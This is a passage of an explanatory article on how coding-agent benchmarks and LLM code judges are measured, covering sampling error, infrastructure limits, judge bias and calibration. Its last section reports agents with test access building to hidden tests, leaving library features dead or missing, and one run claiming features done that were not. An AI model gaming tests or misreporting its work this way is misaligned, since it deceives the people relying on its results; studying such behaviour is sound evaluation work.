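where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Researchers call the first measure pass@k and the second pass^k. If the true success rate p were known, they would simply be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pᵏ. Putting the estimate of 30% into those simpler formulas gives 51% and 9%, which is slightly off because the 30% is itself uncertain.

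So the same ten runs can give a score of 7%, 30% or 53%. The 30% is the right number for someone who will run the agent once and use whatever comes out. The 53% is right only for someone who can run it twice and reliably tell which result is correct, for example with a good test suite of their own. The 7% estimates how often the agent would get this kind of task right twice in a row, with nobody checking.

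Two agents with the same average success rate can also differ in reliability. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 50% however many tries it gets, whether it must succeed once or every time. An agent with an even chance on every task solves 97% of tasks at least once in five tries, but only 3% all five times. A benchmark that measures success over repeated tries should therefore compute it for each task and then average the results, because it can't be calculated from the average success rate alone.

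Retries can also change what a score measures without anyone noticing. If a harness restarts an attempt whenever the hidden tests fail, it produces a pass@k score, even if a leaderboard lists it as a single try. Restarting after a broken network connection is fair as long as every system is treated the same way. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), which tests whether stored memories of past work help coding agents, reruns attempts that ended because of infrastructure failures, and does so for every system it compares. Crashes are harder to classify when the agent may have caused them, for example by using too much memory.

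### How many tasks?

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks someone could have chosen. If the tasks are independent draws and the agent solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the usual 95% range extends about two standard errors in each direction. For an agent that solves 80% of 500 tasks, the range is about plus or minus 3.5 points. This range reflects only chance in which tasks were sampled, not memorized fixes, bad tests or broken tasks that can cap the score.

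Newer benchmarks are often much smaller, because long tasks are expensive to build and run. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists 66 tasks, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 tasks, such as rewriting the version-control program git in another language. Each task has a 20-hour time limit and is scored from 0 to 100%. Partial scores give more information than a pass or fail, but 34 tasks are still a small sample of software engineering.

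Running each task several times helps only in part. With n tasks and m runs of each,

standard error = √[(V + W/m) / n],

where V measures how much the agent's success rate varies from task to task, and W how much its results vary between runs of the same task. More runs reduce only the second part. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) illustrates the problem. It tests eight combinations of model and harness on private company code, with 640 runs in all but only ten tasks. The leading combination, Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, solved 38.8%. If its 80 runs were independent, the range would be about 11 points either way. If all eight runs of a task always gave the same result, there would be only ten independent results, and the range would be about 30 points. The truth is somewhere in between.

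V matters for any claim about tasks other than these ten. Someone who only wants to know how well an agent does these ten can ignore V and get a precise answer from repeated runs.

Tasks from the same project are also not independent. An agent that knows Django's layout has an advantage on every Django task, and an installation problem can spoil all the tasks from one project. If each project has m tasks and results within a project have a correlation of r, the variance of the score is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × r. With ten projects of 50 tasks each and an r of only 0.05, that factor is 3.45. The 500 tasks are then about as informative as 145 independent ones, and the range around a score of 80% widens from ±3.5 points to ±6.5. Nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, so the problem is worse there than in this even split.

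Combining benchmarks can create the same imbalance. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) pools 2,487 tasks from several public benchmarks, but 1,401 of them come from FEA-Bench, so the pooled result mostly reflects performance on adding features. The paper therefore also reports each benchmark separately, and warns that public tasks are not a sample of any particular company's work.

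Choosing tasks by their results causes a different error. If a model solves every task 90% of the time and researchers rerun only the tasks it failed on the first run, its score on those tasks will rise from 0% to about 90% without any change in the model. MemDev-Bench avoids this by taking its baseline from new runs rather than the runs used to sort tasks into groups. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as office colleagues, kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed. The researchers note that this may favour models outside those four, because it removes tasks that the four always solved and keeps tasks that they find difficult.

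### Comparing two models

When two models attempt the same tasks, much of the sampling error affects both equally, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores. A paired comparison uses this. It ignores the tasks on which the models had the same result and looks only at the others. If model A alone solved b tasks out of n and model B alone solved c, then

difference = (b − c) / n

standard error ≈ √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

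Suppose agent A solves 400 of 500 tasks and agent B solves 385, a lead of three points. If we treat their results as two separate samples, the 95% range for the difference is about 5 points either way, so the scores are too close to call. Comparing the agents task by task can narrow that range. If A alone solved 30 tasks and B alone solved 15, the range is 2.6 points either way, and the lead is just large enough to stand out from chance. If A alone solved 65 and B alone solved 50, the lead is still three points, but the range is 4.2 points either way and chance could easily explain it.

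The two published scores are identical in both cases. To make the comparison, a reader needs the result for each task, which launch announcements rarely include. Even then, tasks from the same project should be treated as a group, because a lead that comes entirely from Django may not hold on other projects.

The size of a lead also depends on which tasks are in the set. If both models can solve most of the tasks, a large difference in ability will look small. Only 4.9 points separated Claude Fable 5 from Claude Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and the benchmark's developers cite this as an example of why they built version 3.0, which better separates models of different strength.

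### Memory and time

The machine an agent works on also affects its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where each task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic had noticed that its scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in its own computing cluster. Its system shut down any container that exceeded the recommended memory, even for a moment, while the official leaderboard used a more lenient system.

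The team then ran the same Claude model in the same harness with six levels of resources, from strict enforcement to no limit at all:

1. Between the strict limit and three times the recommended resources, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%. The success rate didn't change by more than chance would explain. Most of the attempts that had crashed were going to fail anyway.
2. Between three times the recommendation and no limit, errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points. Fewer crashes can't account for all of that. With more memory, the agent could also use approaches that had been impossible before, such as installing large libraries or running heavy test suites.

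The overall score rose by 6 points. One task involves fitting a statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing the usual Python data-science packages. Under a strict memory limit, this uses up the available memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and finish the task. The memory limit therefore determines which approach appears more skilled.

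Most SWE-bench tasks need little memory, and giving agents five times as much raised the score by only 1.54 points across 227 tasks with ten runs each. Anthropic saw scores rise with more memory for several of its own models but didn't test other models rigorously.

Anthropic advises readers to distrust leads of less than three points unless the setups are known to match. That is sensible for differences in hardware, but three points isn't a reliable general threshold, because sampling error can produce much larger gaps on a benchmark with 66 tasks.

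Terminal-Bench 4.0 follows Anthropic's method for setting resource limits. Its developers ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources, then chose limits that didn't change the results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the leading models rarely or never reach. Limits on output length still matter for some models. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its maximum output length. The developers had not turned on a setting that allows longer outputs, which they think might have helped.

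They also adopted a numbering system that shows which old results are still valid. If the tasks or the agent's resources change, everyone has to run the benchmark again. If only the grading changes, the old solutions just need regrading, and if only the documentation changes, the old scores stand. By this rule, scores from versions 3.0 and 4.0 are not comparable, even for the same model.

Benchmarks set very different limits on computing resources and time. MemDev-Bench gives an agent one processor, 4 GB of memory and 50 minutes, while ProgramBench gives it 20 processors, 60 GB and six hours. Different tasks should have different limits, but an agent that does well with six hours to experiment may do badly with 50 minutes.

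### Harness, effort and instructions

The harness can affect a score far more than the memory does. According to *The End of Code Review* (2026), GPT-4 solved about 1.7% of SWE-bench with no agent harness and about 12.5% in SWE-agent. That comparison is old, and it mainly shows the value of having any harness. Two good harnesses are usually harder to compare, because they also differ in their time limits, their prompts and the way they shorten long histories.

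*InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on managing computer infrastructure, fixes the exact version of both the harness and the model. It excludes services that choose a model automatically, because the company could change the choice without notice. These rules make the results reproducible, but they can't show how much of a score is due to the harness. Measuring that requires running the same model in several harnesses with the same budget. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) does this with three harnesses, allowing each attempt two million tokens and two hours. One harness uses two agents, a coder and a tester, which share that budget. If each agent had its own, a better score might only reflect twice the computing.

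Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts, and a higher setting costs more. *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital work, varies effort and harness separately, running GPT-6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex at five effort levels and GPT-5.6 Luna in four harnesses. This is the right way to separate the two, but with 77 tasks and one run of each, it can detect only large effects. Some harnesses also adjust the effort themselves. In its notes on Terminal-Bench, Epoch AI points out that an outside evaluator may then be unable to correct for the setting or even find out what it was.

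Even the format of the instructions can change a result. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) described the same small application in five formats, from ordinary prose to formal interface definitions, and had six models build it three times from each format. An LLM judge scored the results from 1 to 10. For the two strongest models, the best and worst formats differed by 0.17 and 0.92 points on average. For the other four, the differences ranged from 0.83 to 2.42 points.

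With three runs per format, much of this could be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received 9.50 for one run and 7.25 for another with the same instructions, a much larger gap than the 0.17 points between its best and worst formats. The best of five noisy averages will also beat the worst even if the format makes no difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest model, built 33% of the required web addresses from the prose description and all of them from the formal definitions. That result is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on the judge.

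### Tables in launch announcements

AI companies usually present a new model in a table beside its competitors. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compared four such tables from one week in September 2026 and found that they combined results from different sources. Google ran its own model but took most competitors' scores from their developers or from public leaderboards. Meta also mixed its own runs with published figures. OpenAI's table repeated whole rows from Anthropic's.

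Copying a published score is reasonable if the conditions were the same, but often they weren't:

| Benchmark | Model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench | Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

The model is the same in both companies' tables, so an almost twofold difference in its score must come from differences in the benchmark version, the harness, the tools, the budget or the scoring. The tables don't show which. Google's table also lists a score of 75.4% for Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld, but Google copied that number from Anthropic, so the agreement doesn't confirm it. On AutomationBench, both tables put the two models in the same order, but the gap between the models is 7.3 points in one table and 3.6 in the other.

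Marie's main concern is that companies may favor their own models. A company may run its new model with the latest harness, the highest effort and carefully tuned settings, while reporting older results or lower-effort runs for competitors. On DeepSWE, Anthropic announced a score of 67.4% for Fable 5.1, Google 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenAI 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra and Meta 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3. The benchmark has 113 tasks, so the 1.7 points between Gemini and Muse Spark amount to about two tasks. Fable trails Muse Spark by about nine tasks, but without matched runs nobody can tell how much of that gap is due to the model.

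## Can a language model be trusted to judge code?

Tests can't determine whether code is readable, whether its design suits the project, or whether an agent followed an instruction that doesn't affect the program's output. Benchmarks that grade whether a maintainer would merge a change have to assess such things. An LLM judge can try to do so without anyone installing the project or writing tests first.

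Canedo's experiment on instruction formats shows that a language model judge can notice problems that an automatic scan misses. The specification forbade the application's services to call one another directly. In 11 of the 90 applications, a scan of the import statements found no violation, but the judge gave 5 or less out of 10 for obeying the rules. According to Canedo, the judge had noticed services that reached each other by indirect routes. In another application, the judge gave a perfect 10 although the scan had found a forbidden import.

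Researchers use language models to judge code in three main ways. The simplest is to have the model judge one solution at a time. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) show a model a written requirement and a program, and ask whether the program meets the requirement. The yes-or-no answers can be used to calculate a pass rate, just as test results can.

A judge can also choose between two solutions to the same problem, as in the experiments in *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026). It then doesn't need a fixed standard for what is good enough. But one solution wins even if both are wrong, so the result ranks the solutions without measuring how many are correct.

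The third format is a rubric, a written scale with criteria for each score. Vague levels such as "slightly helpful" make even human ratings inconsistent, so *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines each level by the work still needed. A program scores 5 if it is ready for use, 4 if it works but needs minor tidying, and 3 if it works but needs major restructuring. A program that doesn't work scores 2 if it needs a minor repair, 1 if it needs a major repair, and 0 if starting again would be quicker.

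### Why 89% agreement can mean very little

Suppose a judge reviews 100 patches, and careful engineers have established that 90 of them are good.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good patches | 87 | 3 | 90 |
| Bad patches | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The judge passed 87 of the 90 good patches but also eight of the ten bad ones, so it agreed with the engineers on 89 of the 100. A program that passed every patch would have agreed on 90.

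Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement Pₒ with the agreement Pₑ that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them passes a patch:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Here the judge passes 95% and the engineers pass 90%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. The observed agreement is 0.89, so kappa is (0.89 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86), or about 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

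The gap between raw agreement and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can be even wider in practice. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measures the side effects of coding agents' work, such as changes to files that nobody asked them to touch. For four of its eleven measures, an LLM judge reads the log of the run. To check the judges, the team had three people label 200 runs and compared the majority label with the verdicts of three models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the majority label 87% of the time on average, but its average kappa was −0.02.

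One of the four measures is whether the agent made unnecessary changes to its working environment, for example by installing packages. On this measure Claude agreed with the people on 98% of runs, with a kappa of −0.01. Because they disagreed on only four of the 200 runs, the negative kappa means that Claude and the people never flagged the same run.

Do and colleagues attribute the low values to the rarity of violations, and a few disagreements can indeed make kappa very low when almost every run is clean. But a sample with hardly any violations can't show that a judge would recognize one. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge they chose for the benchmark, had 92.5% agreement and the same kappa of −0.01 on this measure. The paper's finding that one agent compromised its environment in 53% of runs on one type of task is based on this judge's verdicts. The same judge reached 96.5% agreement and a kappa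 of 0.85 on whether the agent had read the files it needed. A judge therefore needs to be checked separately on each question it answers.

Kappa also changes with the share of patches that are bad. A judge that rejects every bad patch and 3% of the good ones has a kappa of 0.97 if half the patches are bad, but 0.39 if only one in a hundred is. Its rates of false rejection and false acceptance are the same in both cases, which makes them more useful to publish than kappa.

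### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

Anyone who knows both error rates can work back from the judge's pass rate to the true one. Let s be the share of good patches that the judge passes, f the share of bad patches that it passes, and p the true share of good patches. The judge's pass rate is then

q = p × s + (1 − p) × f,

and solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

In the example, s is 87/90 or about 0.967, f is 0.80 and q is 0.95. The formula gives 0.15 / 0.167, which corrects the judge's 95% to the true 90%. Medical researchers use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

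The correction formula works perfectly here because the error rates come from the same 100 patches. Normally, someone measures them on a labelled sample and then applies them to new patches. This judge passes good and bad patches at such similar rates that the formula multiplies any error in the pass rate by six. If the judge passes 97% of another agent's patches, the corrected figure is an impossible 102%.

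Small errors in f also change the corrected rate considerably, and f was estimated from only ten bad patches. If the judge had passed seven of them, the corrected rate would be 94%, and if it had passed nine, it would be 75%. The corrected rate will also be off if f is right for the labelled sample but wrong for the new patches. If an agent makes subtler mistakes, or defends them more convincingly in its comments, the judge will pass more of its bad patches, and a correction based on the old error rates will overstate how good the agent is.

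Even a perfect correction fixes only the average score, which may be enough for a benchmark. It doesn't identify which eight of the 95 passing patches are bad, so it doesn't help someone decide which patch to merge.

### Same code, different note

Researchers can correct for a judge's error rates only if those rates are stable, and Zhao and colleagues cite earlier reasons to doubt that they are. Thakur and colleagues reported in *Judging the Judges* (2025) that only the strongest judge models came close to human ratings, that smaller ones could look stable and still give different scores, and that judges tended to be lenient.

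Zhao and colleagues tested how much a judge's choice depends on things other than the code. They used 5,352 pairs of answers to programming contest problems, with one right and one wrong answer in each pair. The pairs covered three tasks: writing a program, repairing one, and giving the correct output for a test. The judge first worked out its own answer, then chose between the two in the pair.

The team tried twelve cues. One was the order of the answers, and the others were short notes in the prompt. A note might describe the first answer as a refined revision, as the work of a well-known model or as confident in tone, with a contrasting remark about the second. The code stayed the same. The right answer came first in half the trials and second in the other half, while the note always favoured or described the first. These are some of the results for two small open models on program writing,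 as the share of correct choices:

| Note about the first answer | Qwen3-4B, right answer first | Qwen3-4B, right answer second | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, right answer first | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, right answer second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 75.4% | 61.0% | 44.3% |
| Refined revision | 76.7% | 65.5% | 86.9% | 16.8% |
| Confident tone | 76.4% | 66.9% | 92.6% | 8.4% |
| Long and detailed | 57.6% | 80.2% | 30.4% | 72.1% |

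With the note about a confident tone, Qwen2.5-Coder chose the first answer 92.6% of the time when it was right and 91.6% when it was wrong, so its choices depended almost entirely on the note rather than the code. It also judged poorly without a note, where its two results average 52.6%, close to chance.

Qwen3-4B is a better judge, and the notes affected it differently, changing which position it favoured much more than its ability to tell right from wrong. Its accuracy averaged over the two orders is 71.5% without a note and between 69% and 72% with the three notes shown. These results leave out the 51% of trials on this task in which it gave no usable verdict, often because it kept writing until it ran out of space.

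The notes also made the weaker judge look more dependable. Given the same comparison twice without a note, Qwen2.5-Coder repeated its choice 59% of the time. With the confident-tone note, it repeated its choice 86% of the time because it nearly always picked the first answer, so a judge's consistency is not evidence that its judgments are right.

The third judge was a much larger GPT model. On the test-output task, its accuracy fell from 77.46% to 62.51% when a note credited the first answer to the well-known model AlphaCode2 and the second to an anonymous system. (The paper's introduction attributes this fall to a note about formatting and trivia, but its results give 60.96% for that note.) To save money, the team tested GPT only with the right answer first. The fall is odd, because the note always credited the right answer to the well-known model. Without tests in the reverse order, the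 experiment can't show whether the note biased GPT against that answer or just made its judgments less reliable.

The GPT results have a more serious problem. On the test-output task, GPT's published accuracy is exactly 19.03 points above Qwen3-4B's, both without a note and with each of the eleven notes. The gap is always 12.48 points on program writing and 8.50 on repair. Two separately tested models would not differ by the same amount, to two decimal places, in every condition. Without an explanation, the GPT figures, including the fall to 62.51%, can't count as evidence about large judges. The remaining results are good evidence that models with three or four billion parameters are easy to steer. That matters to anyone who uses a small judge to save money, but it is little evidence of how far the leading models can be steered.

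### Rejecting correct code

A judge can also be too strict. Jin and Chen gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. They asked for only a verdict in one prompt, a verdict and an explanation in a second, and a verdict, an explanation and a corrected program in a third. The models rejected more correct programs when they had to justify their verdicts, which Jin and Chen call overcorrection.

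*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, November 2026) repeated the study with six newer models and the same prompts, and checked whether the supposedly correct programs were correct. The table gives the share of these programs that the judges rejected.

| Models and labels | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
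| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six models, labels checked with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six models, labels also checked by hand-picked counterexamples | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The first two rows use the same programs, labels and scoring, so the large drop between them comes from the newer models and their settings. Most of the remaining drop comes from the labels (the last two rows also include Java versions of some tasks). One of the three benchmarks contained tests that the original study's code never ran, so any program that loaded passed. It also repeated 91 tasks across 533 entries, so one wrong label could count against a judge several times.

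Some of the reference programs were wrong. One task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by a given input. For an input of 5, the task's own example gives 4, but 4 factorial is 24, which is not divisible by 5. Of the 424 programs still labeled correct after the stronger tests, Farrag found 79 that failed on some valid input. When a judge rejected one of those 79, it was often right to disagree with the label.

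The lowest figures may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a judge had rejected. They also depend on what counts as a defect. Counting programs as correct when they fail only at a numeric limit, such as the largest integer the language can store, changes the last row to 5.0% and 8.7%.

The replication confirms the direction of Jin and Chen's result but not its size. Asking for an explanation and a fix still produces about 1.4 to 1.6 times as many false rejections in every row. The increase is two correct programs in a hundred under the strictest labels, compared with nineteen in the original study. Stronger models did better still. With the labels from the third row and the longest prompt, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6% of correct programs and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8%.

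Farrag's judges also passed only about 1% of the buggy programs. With error rates this low, the correction formula barely magnifies errors. Applying these rates to coding agents would be risky, because the programs were single functions with planted bugs, while an agent's bad patch is usually a change to a large project that the agent submitted as finished.

When most programs are correct, even a low rate of false rejection can make a substantial share of the rejections wrong. If 10 of every 100 programs are buggy, about a third of the programs rejected under the longest prompt are correct by the strictest labels. If 30 are buggy, the share is about an eighth.

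### Better at ranking than at scoring

Wang and colleagues tested judges on 1,962 programs spanning the full scoring scale from 0 to 5. To get enough bad code of every kind, they had a language model damage working programs by fixed rules. A program whose clear names are replaced with single letters can score at most 4, and one with an off-by-one error can score at most 2. Tests showed whether each program still worked, and people checked the final scores. The team created the zero-score examples by pairing a program with an unrelated task.

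The judges ranked the programs fairly well but scored them too low. If the scores are too low by the same amount for every program, they can still be used to tell which of two agents writes better code. But if every score is a point too low, no program reaches 5, and a benchmark that reports the share of code ready for use would report zero. Average rubric scores are therefore safer for comparing agents than for measuring how good their code is.

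The judges did best on whether a program works, which tests can often check anyway. They were less reliable on readability and design, the main reasons for using a judge, than simple formulas that measure how closely a program's text resembles a reference solution. The comparison may overstate the formulas' reliability, because Wang and colleagues made the worse programs by altering better ones, so the amount of changed text was a good guide to the damage. In ordinary work, a well-designed solution can look nothing like the reference.

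Giving the judge tools and several steps to work through improved the rankings of stronger models, but made the scores of individual programs vary more from run to run. The averages over the whole benchmark hardly changed.

### Does a model favour its own family?

Researchers have reported that language models rate their own text, or text that resembles it, more highly than it deserves. This would be a serious fault in a benchmark, because a company's model, used as a judge, would raise the scores of that company's own agents.

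Canedo used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge code from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, then had GPT-5 score 30 of the applications again. Two of GPT-5's replies were unusable, which left 28.

| Code written by | Applications | Sonnet 4.6's average score | GPT-5's average score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models | 10 | 7.55 | 8.22 | +0.67 |
| OpenAI models | 8 | 6.94 | 7.94 | +1.00 |
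| Google models | 10 | 6.60 | 7.67 | +1.08 |

GPT-5 gave all three model families higher scores than the other judge did. Canedo concludes that GPT-5 is the more lenient judge and that neither judge favours its own family.

The first conclusion is sound for the overall scores, but there is too little data to support the second. Google's code is the natural baseline because neither judge belongs to that family. GPT-5 was no more generous to OpenAI's code than to Google's, so it shows no sign of favouring its own family. The gap between the judges is 0.4 points smaller on Anthropic's code than on Google's, which could mean that Sonnet slightly favours Anthropic's code. But Anthropic's applications also started with the highest scores and so had the least room to rise, and with about ten applications per family, the difference could easily be chance. The paper's figures are also not fully consistent,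 since it gives GPT-5's overall lead as 0.42 points although the lead is at least 0.67 for every family.

Zhao and colleagues also tried adding a note that attributed the first answer to the judge's own model family. With Qwen3-4B, this changed accuracy by less than 3 points on every task. The test covers only bias towards a label. A real preference for code from the judge's own family would more likely come from its familiar style, which can affect the judgement without a label.

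### What each control removes

**Swapping the order** of the answers removes the effect of a judge's preference for the first or second position. The judge compares each pair twice, with the answers exchanged, and a win counts only if the same answer wins both times. Nearly all of Qwen2.5-Coder's choices under the confident-tone note would then become ties. In a real comparison, however, a model's name or a comment about handling every edge case moves with the code, so swapping doesn't cancel its effect. Names and the agent's account of its own work have to be removed from the prompt before judging. Swapping also doesn't help when the judge sees only one solution.

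**Using a judge from another family** guards against self-preference only if no agent in the comparison belongs to the judge's family. It doesn't remove leniency, and an outside judge has biases of its own. Even the two Qwen models, from the same broad family, preferred opposite positions. Canedo's two judges gave the applications overall scores that correlated at only 0.47. If two agents swap places when the judge changes, the difference between them is too small to report.

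**Calibrating against people.** Human labels can be used to measure a judge's error rates and correct its average. The labellers shouldn't see the judge's verdict first, since it could influence them. The hard part is finding enough bad patches. Measuring an 80% false acceptance rate to within ten percentage points takes about 60, which means labelling about 600 randomly drawn patches if one in ten is bad. The sample also needs renewing when the agents or tasks change, and Farrag's 79 faulty programs show that the labels need checking too.

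**Asking for executable evidence.** If a judge claims that a program is wrong, the right test can often settle whether it is. Farrag showed judges the results of running the examples in each requirement, but this made no clear difference to false rejections under the strictest labels. He also let OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, run code while reviewing 300 programs. It caught every buggy program but rejected 18% of the correct ones. In 168 of the 171 runs where it used commands, it replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that, which could show that the correction worked but not that the original was broken.

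To catch mistaken rejections, Jin and Chen run the original program and the judge's corrected version on the same inputs. A filter overturns the rejection if the two behave alike, or if the correction fails the tests and the original passes. In Farrag's replication, the filter overturned 62 of 195 rejections of supposedly correct programs, but it also let through 11 buggy programs that the judges had rejected. TestJack's witness tests are stronger evidence, though they still depend on the judge's interpretation of the task. Readability and design usually can't be checked by running code, so the judge's scores for them are only as good as the human labels behind them.

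## What happens when the agent can run the tests while it works?

Developers usually let a coding agent run the project's tests, read the failures and try again until everything passes. On SWE-bench, however, the agent never sees the tests that decide its score. An agent that can run those tests can find and fix its own mistakes, but it can also stop as soon as the tests pass, even if other parts of the job are unfinished.

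Ma and colleagues studied both effects with the task from the first section, in which an agent has to rebuild a React data table as an Angular library.

### One table, built 18 times

The table comes from Fluent UI, Microsoft's official collection of interface components. Users can sort and select its rows, resize its columns and move between cells with the keyboard. The agent is told to produce building blocks that other developers can use in their own applications, not "monolithic demos".

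The 222 hidden tests open a browser, click and type, and check how the table responds. A library component does nothing until an application displays it, so the tests run on a demo application, a set of example pages that are supposed to use the library. Because the tests check only how these pages behave, a working page passes whether its code is in the library or in the demo.

Both agents were versions of GitHub's Copilot CLI, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. Each did the task three times under each of three conditions:

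- **No tests.** The agent checked its work however it liked and stopped when it thought it had finished.
- **Tests with a caution.** The agent could run the tests at any time and see each test's name and result, but not its code. The instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal".
- **Tests without the caution.** The instructions told the agent to fix whatever failed and run the tests again. It should stop when the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

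Without the tests, the agents scored between 148 and 189 out of 222. With them, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. The twelfth run scored 161. In that run, the GPT agent opened the help page of the test command but never ran a test, and it stopped after about nine minutes.

The six runs without access to the tests produced real but unfinished libraries. The agents wrote their own unit tests, which check pieces of code without opening a browser and so missed much of the interactive behaviour. In one run, Claude considered a browser test but decided against it on the grounds that the unit tests covered the logic. That run had the best score of the six, 189, but still missed 33 behaviours.

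Access to the tests also made the agents work much longer. Claude stopped after 17 to 27 minutes without the tests, but worked for one to almost four hours when it had them and ran them 35 to 114 times. The higher scores therefore reflect far more work as well as better feedback.

### Where the code ended up

Ma and colleagues then audited the code for four features that have to keep track of something: row selection, sorting, column widths and keyboard navigation. For each feature, they looked for code in the library that manages it and for calls to that code from the demo. There were three possible verdicts:

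- **In use.** The demo calls the library's code.
- **Dead.** The library contains the feature, but the demo never calls it and has its own copy.
- **Missing.** The library has no code for the feature, or only draws it on the screen, and the demo does the rest.

The table shows how many of the four features were dead or missing in the library in each run with access to the tests.

| Agent and condition | Scores out of 222 | Features dead or missing |
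|---|---|---|
| Claude, with the caution | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude, without the caution | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT, with the caution | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| GPT, without the caution | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

In 7 of these 12 runs, at least one tested feature was in the demo rather than the library. In total, 12 features were dead and 8 were missing. One GPT run put everything into a single 1,758-line file and delivered no library. Its final message still listed sorting, selection and resizing as done and reported that all the tests had passed.

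The scores don't distinguish these runs from the others. Claude scored 222 both when all four features were in the library and when three of them were outside it.

To check the audit, the researchers disabled parts of the libraries and ran the tests again. In one GPT run and one Claude run that had each passed all 29 resizing tests, they replaced the function that sets column widths with one that does nothing. The GPT demo still passed all 29 tests, while the Claude demo failed 12. They also disabled the other 11 dead features, and no test result changed. When they disabled keyboard navigation in two libraries whose demos did use it, 15 of 34 tests failed in one and 7 of 34 in the other.

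The results for the dead features were predictable, since code that nothing calls can't affect a test. They mainly confirm that the audit had not overlooked a call. But they also show that someone could break a feature in the product the agent had been asked to deliver, and the product would still get full marks for that feature.

The dead code isn't necessarily bad, since a developer might connect it to an application and find that it works. Ma and colleagues could have measured this, because they wrote demos for the runs without tests and used them to score those libraries. Scoring the dead features with demos too would show whether access to the tests left the libraries better or worse. Without that, a perfect score is no evidence about the dead code.

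The paper lists dead or missing features in 7 of the 12 runs with tests and none of the 6 without, but this comparison can't establish that access to the tests caused the problem. Ma and colleagues wrote the demos for the six runs without tests and made them call the libraries, so those verdicts reflect the researchers' choice rather than the agents'. They say that none of the six agents delivered a demo, although one agent's final message describes a demo app it had built. In another of the six runs, the library had no code for moving between cells with the arrow keys, which the audit's own definition would seem to class as missing.

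### Did the agents treat the tests as the goal?

Ma and colleagues think the agents did, and call this "building to the test". In their view, the agents don't choose a suitable way to check their own work unless someone supplies one. They otherwise rely on unit tests that miss most of the interaction, and when they are given a test suite, they consider the work finished when it passes.

Some of the agents' remarks support this. One GPT run planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", and its library turned out to have no selection, sorting or resizing. Claude also neglected things that the tests didn't check. Its three runs without tests all included the file needed to publish an Angular library and 10 or 11 files of unit tests. None of its six runs with access included either, even when the demo used the library properly. (An agent with 222 tests to run has less reason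 to write its own, but the tests are no substitute for the missing publishing file.)

But the remarks don't reliably show what an agent will deliver. In another run, Claude said it would look at the tests to find the "minimum implementation needed", then built a library that handled all four features.

Another possible explanation is that only the agents with access to the tests had to build a demo, because the tests don't run without one. An agent that has to produce a long list of example pages might put code straight into them because that is quicker, even if it never saw a test result. Ma and colleagues reply that developers of interface components normally build such demos and that a competent engineer would use the library in them. That is a fair criticism of the agents' work, but it doesn't show what caused the behavior. Testing agents that have to build the demo but can't run the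 tests would help to separate the two explanations.

The wording of the instructions may also matter. It can't be the whole explanation, because every version demanded a reusable library and the GPT agent bypassed the library both times it used the tests under the caution. But Claude bypassed it only without the caution. Across both agents, the library was bypassed in 5 of the 6 runs without the caution and in 2 of the 5 runs that had the caution and used the tests, a difference that could be chance. The caution also wasn't the only difference between the two sets of instructions, because the version without it dropped a reminder that the React original settles unclear cases and added an instruction to verify the work with the tests.

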